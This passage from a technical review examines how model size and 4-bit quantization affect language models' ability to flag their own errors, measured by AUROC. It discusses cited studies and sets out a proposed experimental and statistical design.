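| 3B | 0.549 | 0.722 | 0.384 | 0.689 | 0.189 | 0.608 |
| 8B | 0.691 | 0.715 | 0.519 | 0.691 | 0.283 | 0.640 |
| 70B | 0.728 | 0.503 | 0.706 | 0.557 | 0.503 | 0.595 |

Every model in the table ran at 16 bits, so quantization can't have caused the fall at 70B. That model's entropy did not predict its errors on clean questions. The standard error is about 0.02, so chance doesn't explain the drop from 0.715. But the three smaller models differ by at most 0.04, and the 3B and 8B models are practically equal. The evidence for a decline with size in Llama therefore comes almost entirely from the 70B model.

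### Why the peak appears at 4 bits

Ayadi and colleagues explain the advantage of 4 bits with two observations. They measured how far each quantized copy's token probabilities had moved from the original's, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_k P_k \log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

where $P$ is the original's distribution over the next token and $Q$ the copy's. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. At 4 bits it stayed small for Llama models of 1B, 3B and 8B. At 3 bits it was noticeably larger, though it shrank as the models grew, and at 2 bits it was larger still. An 8-bit copy stays even closer to its original than a 4-bit copy, but at equal $B$ the 4-bit model has twice the parameters. On their account, the extra parameters are worth more than the extra precision until rounding moves the model too far from the original.

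This explanation works well for accuracy, which kept rising with model size. It can't explain an advantage in AUROC beyond the peak, where models with more parameters score lower.

A simpler explanation covers much of the pattern. Suppose rounding had no effect on AUROC at all. Each model would keep its 16-bit score at every precision, and only the memory would change:

| Model | AUROC at any precision | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
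|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.683 | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 3B | 0.722 | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 8B | 0.715 | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70B | 0.503 | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |

On a chart of AUROC against memory, the 4-bit curve would have the same shape and height as the 16-bit curve but peak at a quarter of the memory. With a small memory budget, 4 bits would look better because a model closer to the peak would fit. With 35 GB, 4 bits would look worse, because the 70B model at 4 bits would score 0.503, while the 8B model at 16 bits would score 0.715 in less than half the memory. Using 4 bits would save memory without making a model better at detecting its own errors.

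To show that rounding itself helps, a study would need to find a higher peak at 4 bits than at 16. Ayadi and colleagues report that several 4-bit methods raised the 8B model's AUROC on altered questions. But their main charts exaggerate any such benefit because they show only the best method at each bit width. For the 8B model, they could choose from seven methods at 4 bits but had only one model at 16. With a standard error of about 0.016 and independent errors, the best of even five equally good copies would score almost 0.02 too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller because all the copies answered the same questions. In a separate comparison by method, 4-bit copies often matched or beat the originals, so selection is unlikely to explain all of the reported gain.

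At 1B, 3B and 8B, the 4-bit copy with the best AUROC on clean questions used GPTQ, while the most accurate copy used AWQ or HQQ (half-quadratic quantization, which needs no sample text). A user choosing a single 4-bit copy at these sizes therefore can't get both the best accuracy and the best AUROC.

### What a single curve assumes

Ayadi and colleagues describe each performance measure $\mathcal{L}$ with a quadratic in the logarithm of total bits:

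$$\mathcal{L}(B) = a(\log B)^2 + b\log B + c$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted. Because $B$ is a product, its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log B = \log N + \log p$$

A single curve in $B$ depends only on this sum. It therefore predicts the same score whether we double the parameters of an 8B model at 4 bits (16B at 4 bits) or double its bits per parameter (8B at 8 bits). In the Llama accuracies from Lee and colleagues, the model with fewer total bits scored higher, which contradicts any single rising curve.

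Such a curve also fixes the interaction between size and precision in advance. Expanding the squared term gives

$$a(\log N + \log p)^2 = a(\log N)^2 + a(\log p)^2 + 2a\,\log N\,\log p$$

The last term is an interaction whose coefficient depends on the curvature $a$. If the AUROC rises and then falls with $B$, $a$ is negative, and the equation implies that extra bits help large models less than small ones, even if no one has tested this. The equation also omits training history, which *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* found to affect the loss from rounding.

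Fitting a separate curve for each bit width avoids the problem. Along each curve, $p$ is constant and only the number of parameters changes, and the curves can differ in height and shape. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found that power laws in both parameters and bits fitted their accuracy data poorly. Their curves for different precisions were nearly parallel, except at 3 bits, so a shared curve plus an offset for each precision described them well. If those curves were straight lines in $\log B$, the effects of size and precision on accuracy would add, with no interaction.

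Ayadi and colleagues' equation contains only $B$, but they also fitted a separate curve for each bit width, so their conclusions don't assume that doubling the parameters has the same effect as doubling the bits. However, little data supports each curve, which has three coefficients fitted to at most four Llama sizes. Their list of the best methods covers only three sizes at 2 bits and three at 3 bits, and a quadratic can pass exactly through any three such points.

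The curves also estimate results for sizes missing from a model family. A 4-bit model needs 32B parameters to use as much memory as the 8B Llama model at 16 bits, but these Llama models include nothing between 8B and 70B, so the comparison at that value of $B$ depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Qwen3 is better suited to the question because its 8B model at 16 bits can be compared directly with its 32B model at 4 bits.

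### Comparisons that change one factor

The Llama grid contains cleaner comparisons than the equal-memory ones. HQQ covers all four model sizes at 2, 3, 4 and 8 bits. Comparing the four 4-bit HQQ copies isolates the effect of size, as far as the models' different training allows. Comparing the 8B model's HQQ copies isolates the effect of the number of bits, and adding the 16-bit original shows the total loss from rounding. One could use all sixteen copies to estimate the interaction between size and number of bits with the quantization method held constant. Charts that show only the best method at each bit width don't allow this estimate, because the method may change from one point to the next.

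At equal $B$, both factors always change. The survey by Tao and colleagues happens to include the Qwen3 pair that opened this section, along with the 32B model at full precision, so it can separate the two steps. These are approximate AUROCs on MMLU-Pro with reasoning off, taking the AWQ copy to have the usual 4 bits:

| Signal | 8B, 16-bit | 32B, 16-bit | 32B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
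| Token probabilities | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Hedging | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

From left to right, the first step changes only the model, and the second changes only its precision. For token probabilities, the 4-bit 32B model is ahead of the 16-bit 8B model by 0.11, because the larger model adds 0.12 and rounding subtracts 0.01. The 16-bit 8B model is slightly ahead on the other two signals, so the best use of 15 GB depends on which signal the system will use. Even the 0.12 gain is uncertain, because the 8B model's 0.57 is lower than both the 4B model's 0.65 and the 14B model's 0.70.

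### How a better model can get a lower AUROC

AUROC ranks a model's right answers against its own wrong ones, so each model faces a different test. A larger model may correct the mistakes that were easy to spot and keep those it was sure about. In this invented example, two models answer the same 1,000 questions:

| Kind of error | Errors, small model | Errors, large model | AUROC against right answers |
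|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 200 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Confident | 100 | 80 | 0.50 |
| All errors | 300 | 100 | 0.77 small, 0.58 large |

The large model makes fewer errors of both kinds, including the confident errors that are most dangerous to a user, but its AUROC is much lower. *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties* (2025) reports a mild real case. On questions about objects in images, a 32B Qwen model had a slightly lower AUROC than a 7B one because it was more often highly confident when wrong.

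Higher accuracy doesn't always have this effect. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) found a rank correlation of 0.03 between accuracy and AUROC among 484 image classifiers. The classifier with the highest AUROC was the fourth most accurate. Better confidence estimates on everything else may offset the harder errors that remain.

This effect alone also cannot explain the 70B Llama result. The 8B model made 309 errors per 1,000 clean questions, and the 70B model made 272. Suppose the larger model had corrected 37 of the smaller one's errors and left every other answer and confidence unchanged. Even if those 37 had been the least confident of all the answers, the AUROC would have fallen only to 0.64. The 70B model's AUROC was 0.503, so it must also have made different mistakes or distributed its confidence differently.

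The altered questions give the explanation some support. They lowered the AUROC of the three smaller models but raised that of the 70B model. At intensity 16, the 70B model made about 225 more errors per 1,000 questions. If its original errors stayed as hard to detect as before, the new ones would need an AUROC of about 0.71 to produce the overall 0.595. That is close to the 8B model's score on clean questions, so the alterations may have added ordinary mistakes that the 70B model could detect. The rise at intensity 4 is harder to explain this way. With only 22 extra errors, the AUROC would have stayed just below the reported 0.557 even if the model had given all of them its lowest confidence, so its confidence in other answers probably changed too.

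The entropy measure may also put large models at a disadvantage. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that entropy over words treats different phrasings as different answers. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, for an entropy of 0.94. Combining the two ways of saying Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues do this by sampling several answers and grouping those that imply each other. In OPT models from 2.7B to 30B, the advantage of this measure over the alternatives grew with size. Ayadi and colleagues did not separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the answer, so part of an apparent decline in a larger model could come from wording.

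Results from other models suggest that AUROC levels off as models grow, rather than collapsing. In *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), seven uncertainty scores for OPT models on TriviaQA each gained 0.03 to 0.04 in AUROC from 2.7B to 13B, then lost less than 0.01 at 30B. In the Qwen3 results from Tao and colleagues, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence stopped improving at about 4B, and neither it nor the AUROC of the token probabilities collapsed at 32B.

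Most of the studies in which size helped compared small models, and the Llama AUROC also rose from 1B to 3B. Their results conflict with those of Ayadi and colleagues mainly at much larger sizes. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) generally kept improving up to 52B, which makes a general decline less likely. The 70B model's score of 0.503 may be specific to that model or to token entropy. Scoring a second very large model by both entropy and P(True) would help to determine which.

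## What each design can separate, and a design that separates both

The studies above isolate different effects because they let different factors vary. The table sorts them by design.

| Design | What varies | What stays constant | Effect it can isolate | Rival explanations that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many developers, mixed precision (Tao and colleagues, all 80 models) | size, developer, training, some precisions | questions, prompt | none | any difference between developers |
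| Several developers, one precision (Cacioli) | size, developer, training | precision, questions, prompt | none | developer; rounding that harms some models more |
| Small 16-bit model against large 4-bit model (*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*) | size, precision, developer | test images | none | each of the three factors |
| One family, one nominal precision (Shen) | size | developer, questions, prompt | size at that precision | training text per parameter, distillation, tuning |
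| One model and its rounded copy (Proskurina and colleagues) | precision | training, questions | precision at that size, for that method | lower accuracy of the copy |
| The same, with one sampled run per format (*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*) | precision | training, questions, software | precision, in principle | sampling noise |
| Three of four cells (Ferdous) | size at 4 bits, precision at 2B | family, images, prompt | one simple effect of each factor | reply format, training text per parameter |
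| Equal memory (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer) | size and precision together | total bits | net result of the trade | a gain from size that hides a loss from rounding |
| Grid of sizes, bits and methods (Ayadi and colleagues) | size, precision, method | questions | both effects and their interaction, at a constant method | training history, selection of the best method |

Only the grid can measure the separate effects of model size and numerical precision as well as their interaction, but it covers too few model families to support a general claim. A better design would repeat the grid in more families and run every cell more than once.

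### The full design

Separating the two effects requires at least two sizes at two precisions in each of several families. A stronger design uses six families with three sizes each. The third size shows whether the trend across sizes is a straight line. Each model runs at 16 bits and as two 4-bit copies made with different methods. If every version answers the same 1,000 questions three times, the total is 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 runs and 162,000 answers.

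The questions, the order of the options, the prompt, the decoding rule and the software stay the same throughout. The experimenter makes each 4-bit copy from the 16-bit model being tested instead of downloading one. Chat templates have to differ between families, but each family uses the same template at every size and precision.

The design needs more than one quantization method. *Gated Relational Alignment via Confidence-based Distillation for Efficient VLMs* (2026) compares its own method with five others on Qwen2-VL 2B, the small model that Ferdous used. The average score over eight benchmarks was 64.0 at 16 bits and between 60.4 and 62.3 with those five methods at 4 bits. On one benchmark, Hallusion, the score fell by 0.2 points with simple rounding and by more than 3 with AWQ. These are task scores, but confidence could vary between methods in the same way.

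Each method also has settings. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) includes 16 different 4-bit versions of Qwen3-8B, with groups of 32 to 1,024 weights and 8 to 1,024 samples of calibration text. If each group has one 16-bit scale, increasing the group size from 32 to 1,024 reduces storage from 4.5 to about 4.02 bits per weight. The experimenter should therefore choose the settings in advance and use the same ones for every model.

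The decoding temperature should match the intended use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it just to reduce noise. In his example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Always taking the more probable answer turns these chances into zeros and ones, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

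Collecting several answers to each question is a better remedy. In a similar example, two answers per question instead of one cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

### The statistical model

Let $y$ be the error-detection AUROC of one model at one precision. Then

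$$y = \alpha_f + \beta_f \log_2\frac{N}{N_0} + \gamma_f\,q + \delta_f\,q\,\log_2\frac{N}{N_0} + \varepsilon$$

where $f$ is the family, $N$ the parameter count and $N_0$ a reference size, here 2B. The variable $q$ is 0 at 16 bits and 1 at 4 bits, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The values below come from the invented table in the first section, where the 2B model scored 0.80 at 16 bits and 0.70 at 4 bits, and the 7B model scored 0.88 and 0.86.

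| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_f$ (family intercept) | AUROC of a 2B model at 16 bits | 0.80 |
| $\beta_f$ (size slope) | gain from each doubling of size at 16 bits | 0.044 |
| $\gamma_f$ (precision effect) | change from quantizing a 2B model | −0.10 |
| $\delta_f$ (interaction) | change in the precision effect with each doubling of size | 0.044 |

Going from 2B to 7B is 1.81 doublings, so the size slope and the interaction each add 0.08. For the 7B model at 4 bits, the equation gives 0.80 + 0.08 − 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.86. With two quantization methods, each needs its own $\gamma_f$ and $\delta_f$. The experimenter should decide in advance whether to analyse plain AUROC or its log-odds, because the interaction can depend on that choice.

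The subscript $f$ lets every family have its own slopes. A general claim about size concerns the average slope $\beta$ over all families, including those that nobody tested. Its standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta) = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{F}}$$

where $F$ is the number of families, $\tau$ the true spread of slopes between them, and $\sigma$ the error in measuring one family's slope. Asking more questions reduces only $\sigma$.

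In Shen's ARC results, for example, the AUROC changed per doubling of model size by 0.028 in Qwen2.5, 0.002 in Llama and −0.002 in Gemma 3, measured from the smallest to the largest model in each family. The average is 0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.030 to 0.049, so we can't tell from these three families whether size helps in general. The three slopes have a standard deviation of 0.016, of which measurement error might account for roughly 0.010. If so, using unlimited questions would narrow the interval from ±0.040 to about ±0.031, while testing six families with the same spread and the original number of questions would narrow it to ±0.017.

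Model families count separately only if they were trained reasonably independently. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from one developer, and a DeepSeek model distilled into Llama shares most of its training history with Llama.

The size slope also absorbs anything else that changes with size. One might try to remove the effect of training text by adding a term for tokens per parameter, $D/N$. But if every model in a family saw the same number of tokens $D$, then

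$$\log\frac{D}{N} = \log D - \log N$$

and within the family this term carries exactly the same information as size. Separating the two requires families whose developers gave each size a different amount of text, or saved checkpoints such as Pythia's.

### How many questions each cell needs

The precision of an AUROC depends on the numbers of right and wrong answers. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for its standard error that they developed for medical imaging. With $n_R$ right answers, $n_W$ wrong answers and a true AUROC of $\theta$, it is

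$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_R-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n_W-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_R\,n_W}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random right answers both outrank one wrong answer, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one right answer outranks two wrong ones. For an AUROC of 0.80, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711. With 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones,

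$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 89 \times 0.0267 + 9 \times 0.0711}{900}} \approx 0.059$$

With ten times as many of each, the standard error falls to 0.019.

These figures may be optimistic. The expressions for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume exponential distributions, with confidence more spread out among the right answers than among the wrong ones. Language models often show the opposite, with right answers bunched near full confidence. Swapping the two groups in the formula covers that case:

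| Right answers | Wrong answers | SE, right answers more spread out | SE, wrong answers more spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| 900 | 10 | 0.052 | 0.085 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| 700 | 300 | 0.014 | 0.017 |

Adding 810 right answers to the first row barely improves the estimate, because the ten wrong answers still limit it. So questions that a model gets wrong about a third of the time are much more informative than easy ones.

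An interaction is calculated from four AUROCs. If their errors are independent and equal, the interaction's standard error is twice that of a single AUROC. At 90% accuracy, the interaction's standard error is about 0.12 with 100 questions and 0.04 with 1,000, so an interaction of 0.08 would be undetectable with 100 questions and only just detectable with 1,000.

For a simple comparison of two curves, Hanley and McNeil calculate that a one-sided test needs 176 correct and 176 incorrect answers per curve to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between areas under the curve of 0.825 and 0.900. A model with 90% accuracy would need to answer 1,760 questions to produce 176 errors. The calculation assumes separate cases for the two curves, and using the same questions for both reduces the number needed.

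### Pairing and clustering

When two versions of a model answer the same questions, an unusually hard set tends to lower both scores. Their errors are then correlated, and the standard error of the difference becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\,\mathrm{SE}_2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to estimate it for two AUROCs from the same cases. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.019 and $r$ is 0.6, pairing lowers the standard error of the difference from 0.026 to 0.017.

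For the full design, bootstrapping is easier than a formula. An item-paired bootstrap works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take its answers from every size, precision, method and run.
3. Recalculate all the AUROCs, the simple effects and the interaction.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

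Drawing questions separately for each model would lose the benefit of pairing. Treating three answers to one question as answers to three different questions would make the interval too narrow.

The same problem arises when questions come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage. The bootstrap should then draw whole clusters. In real data from Anthropic models, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on the reading benchmark DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The questions therefore gave only as much information as about one-ninth that number of independent questions. In Ferdous's experiment, each cluster is a photograph with all 19 of its versions.

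When many predictions come from the same text, the relevant sample can be much smaller than the number of predictions. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) scores about 89,000 predictions for each Qwen2.5 model, but they come from only 96 source texts, so the relevant sample for a claim about new texts is 96.

This kind of bootstrap measures uncertainty from the sampling of questions, for the families tested. To include uncertainty about new families, the analyst also has to let the slopes vary between families, as in the model above.

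Calibration error needs extra care because resampling adds noise to every bin. The measure takes absolute values, so noise in either direction can raise the error. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) notes that bootstrapped values are too high when the true error is small. In one of its results, the calibration error was 0.037, below the entire interval of 0.042 to 0.117.

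### Models with unequal accuracy

A larger model usually makes fewer errors, and those that remain may be harder to detect. One remedy is to compare the models only on questions that both answered correctly or both answered incorrectly, so that the two AUROCs use the same questions as right and wrong cases.

In the previous section's invented example, the small model made 300 errors and had an AUROC of 0.77, while the large one made 100 and had an AUROC of 0.58. If the small model also made all of the large model's errors, matching would leave both with the same 100 errors. Both would then score 0.58, and the apparent disadvantage of size would disappear.

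Matching discards the questions on which the models differ, including every mistake that the larger one corrected. It therefore compares self-assessment on a selected set of questions and provides little evidence about which model is safer to use. The report should still include the full-set AUROC and the risk-coverage area.

Stratifying questions by difficulty keeps more of the data. The experimenter uses separate reference models to sort the questions into, say, five levels of difficulty. If the tested models defined the levels, a question could count as hard just because one of them happened to get it wrong. Computing an AUROC within each level compares right and wrong answers to similarly difficult questions, and averaging the five AUROCs with fixed weights gives every model the same mix of difficulty.

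Strata also need enough errors. If the analyst leaves out conditions with no errors, as Ferdous does, a more accurate model is likely to lose more conditions, so the averages for two models can cover different images. The full design should average only over conditions in which every version makes a minimum number of errors.

Changing the measure does not remove the problem. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* recommends meta-d′ over AUROC when task sensitivity varies, but notes that recent work has challenged the claim that the M-ratio is independent of that sensitivity.

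### Missing confidence reports

Small and quantized models sometimes omit the confidence number they are asked to state. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) proposes a table that reports the number of items, the exclusions, the counts of right and wrong answers, and how the experimenter measured confidence. Such a table matters for the paper's own data, because 12 of 33 models answered only 598 to 1,499 of up to 1,500 questions.

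The main analysis should keep every answer, because reporting the exclusions doesn't correct for them. It should treat a missing confidence number as the deployed system would, for example by sending the case to a person, which amounts to giving the answer the lowest confidence. But if format failures mostly accompany wrong answers, as Tao and colleagues found in small models, this rule raises the model's score for failing to follow instructions. A second analysis that treats missing numbers as ties shows how much of the score comes from this effect.

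The experimenter can also calculate the lowest and highest AUROC possible given the missing confidence numbers. For Ferdous's quantized 2B model, the earlier estimate was that 41% of pairs have both numbers, with an AUROC of 0.61 on those pairs. The overall AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 0.41 × 0.61 = 0.25 to 0.25 + 0.59 = 0.84. With so many numbers missing, the experimenter can't tell from the observed scores alone whether the model's stated confidence is useful.

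### Claiming that there is no effect

If a difference is not statistically significant, the true difference may be zero, or the experiment may be too small to detect it. To support a claim of no effect, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the experimenter chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The two versions count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies within the margin.

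*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* includes an equivalence test, but of the effect of training, not quantization. The margin was ±0.17 in meta-d′. In geography, the estimated change was only 0.059, but the interval ran from −0.470 to 0.324. This interval is 0.79 wide and the margin spans only 0.34, so the test could not have shown equivalence whatever the estimate.

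The choice of equivalence margin can decide the result. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, calibration error fell by 0.69 percentage points from Qwen2.5 0.5B to 14B. From 14B to 72B it changed by −0.07 points, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.16. The interval for 14B to 72B supports equivalence with a margin of 0.3 points but not with 0.2.

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tests 4B and 9B models at both 16 and 4 bits, but it measures task success, not self-assessment. It cautiously states that the comparison "does not identify a precision effect at these sizes". But it then describes the 4-bit 9B model (80.0%) as having the same task performance as the 16-bit one (81.3%), a claim of equivalence that needs a margin for how large a difference still counts as equivalent.

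Showing equivalence takes more data than many experimenters expect. Suppose the margin is 0.03 in AUROC and the paired standard error is 0.017 with 1,000 questions. The 90% interval is then about ±0.027, so the test succeeds only if the estimate is almost exactly zero. If there is truly no difference, an 80% chance of success would take about 2,600 questions.

### Numerical noise at full precision

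The 16-bit baseline's answers can also vary between runs, even when the model always picks its most probable token. Computers round the results of additions, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the hardware and the batch size (the number of prompts it processes together). If two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

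Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured this with four models with 7B or 8B parameters on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated this in BF16, FP16 and the 32-bit format FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

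| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the accuracy by 3.3 points, but a standard deviation of 9.15 still means the best and worst configurations differed by at least six problems, or 20 points. The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning, which give small differences more chances to grow. On MATH500, the first model's accuracy varied much less, although more than 90% of its outputs diverged in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

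Yuan and colleagues measured token probabilities but not self-assessment. In one BF16 example, the probability of the token "know" was 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in another, at the point where the two answers diverged. Shifts of this size could reorder answers with similar internal confidence. The effect is probably smaller for multiple-choice answers, which have few tokens, but it may not be zero.

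The full design should use the same 16-bit format for every baseline, because FP16 keeps more digits than BF16. It should also repeat some runs with another batch size. If two 16-bit runs differ in AUROC by 0.03, a difference of 0.03 between 16-bit and 4-bit runs is not evidence that quantization does harm.

Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for single runs without random sampling. They also offer LayerCast, which stores the weights at 16 bits but calculates in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged. Another approach makes the calculation independent of the batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), an implementation by Thinking Machines Lab removes the variation on a single device but slows matrix multiplication by about 20%. These methods make a result repeatable,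 but it can still depend on an arbitrary order of addition. Varying the batch size shows how much that order affects the result.

### When the largest model does not fit

The most direct solution is to rent a larger GPU for the missing runs. Changing the hardware can itself alter the output, so the experimenter should also repeat at least one of the other configurations on that GPU.

An 8-bit copy can also stand in for the 16-bit model at half the memory. In *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (2025), one Qwen3 model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 20.9 both at 16 bits and with 8-bit GPTQ, but 25.8 with 4-bit AWQ. Its average accuracy over six benchmarks was about 53% at 16 and 8 bits and 50% at 4. The study did not measure confidence, and other 8-bit methods have done serious damage to some models, so the stand-in needs a test of its own:

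| | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | run | run | run |
| 3B | run | run | run |
| 7B | does not fit | run | run |

If the 8-bit copies are equivalent to the originals within a stated margin at 2B and 3B, the 8-bit 7B model is a reasonable substitute for the original. This assumes that 8-bit rounding does not become more harmful between 3B and 7B.

Another option is to use smaller pairs of models. At 16 bits, the weights of a 0.5B model need about 1 GB and those of a 3B model about 6 GB, so all four cells fit on a 16 GB card. This gives a complete estimate of the interaction over that range of sizes, though the estimate may not extend to 7B.

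Without any of these runs, the maximum AUROC of 1 still gives a bound. If $S_{16}$ and $S_4$ are the small model's scores and $L_4$ is the large model's score at 4 bits, then

$$\text{interaction} \ge (S_{16} - S_4) - (1 - L_4)$$

For Ferdous's missing 7B cell, this gave a lower bound of 0.13, before allowing for sampling error. The bound is informative only when the large model scores close to 1. In the invented table, it is 0.10 − 0.14 = −0.04, so the larger model could lose either less or more from rounding.
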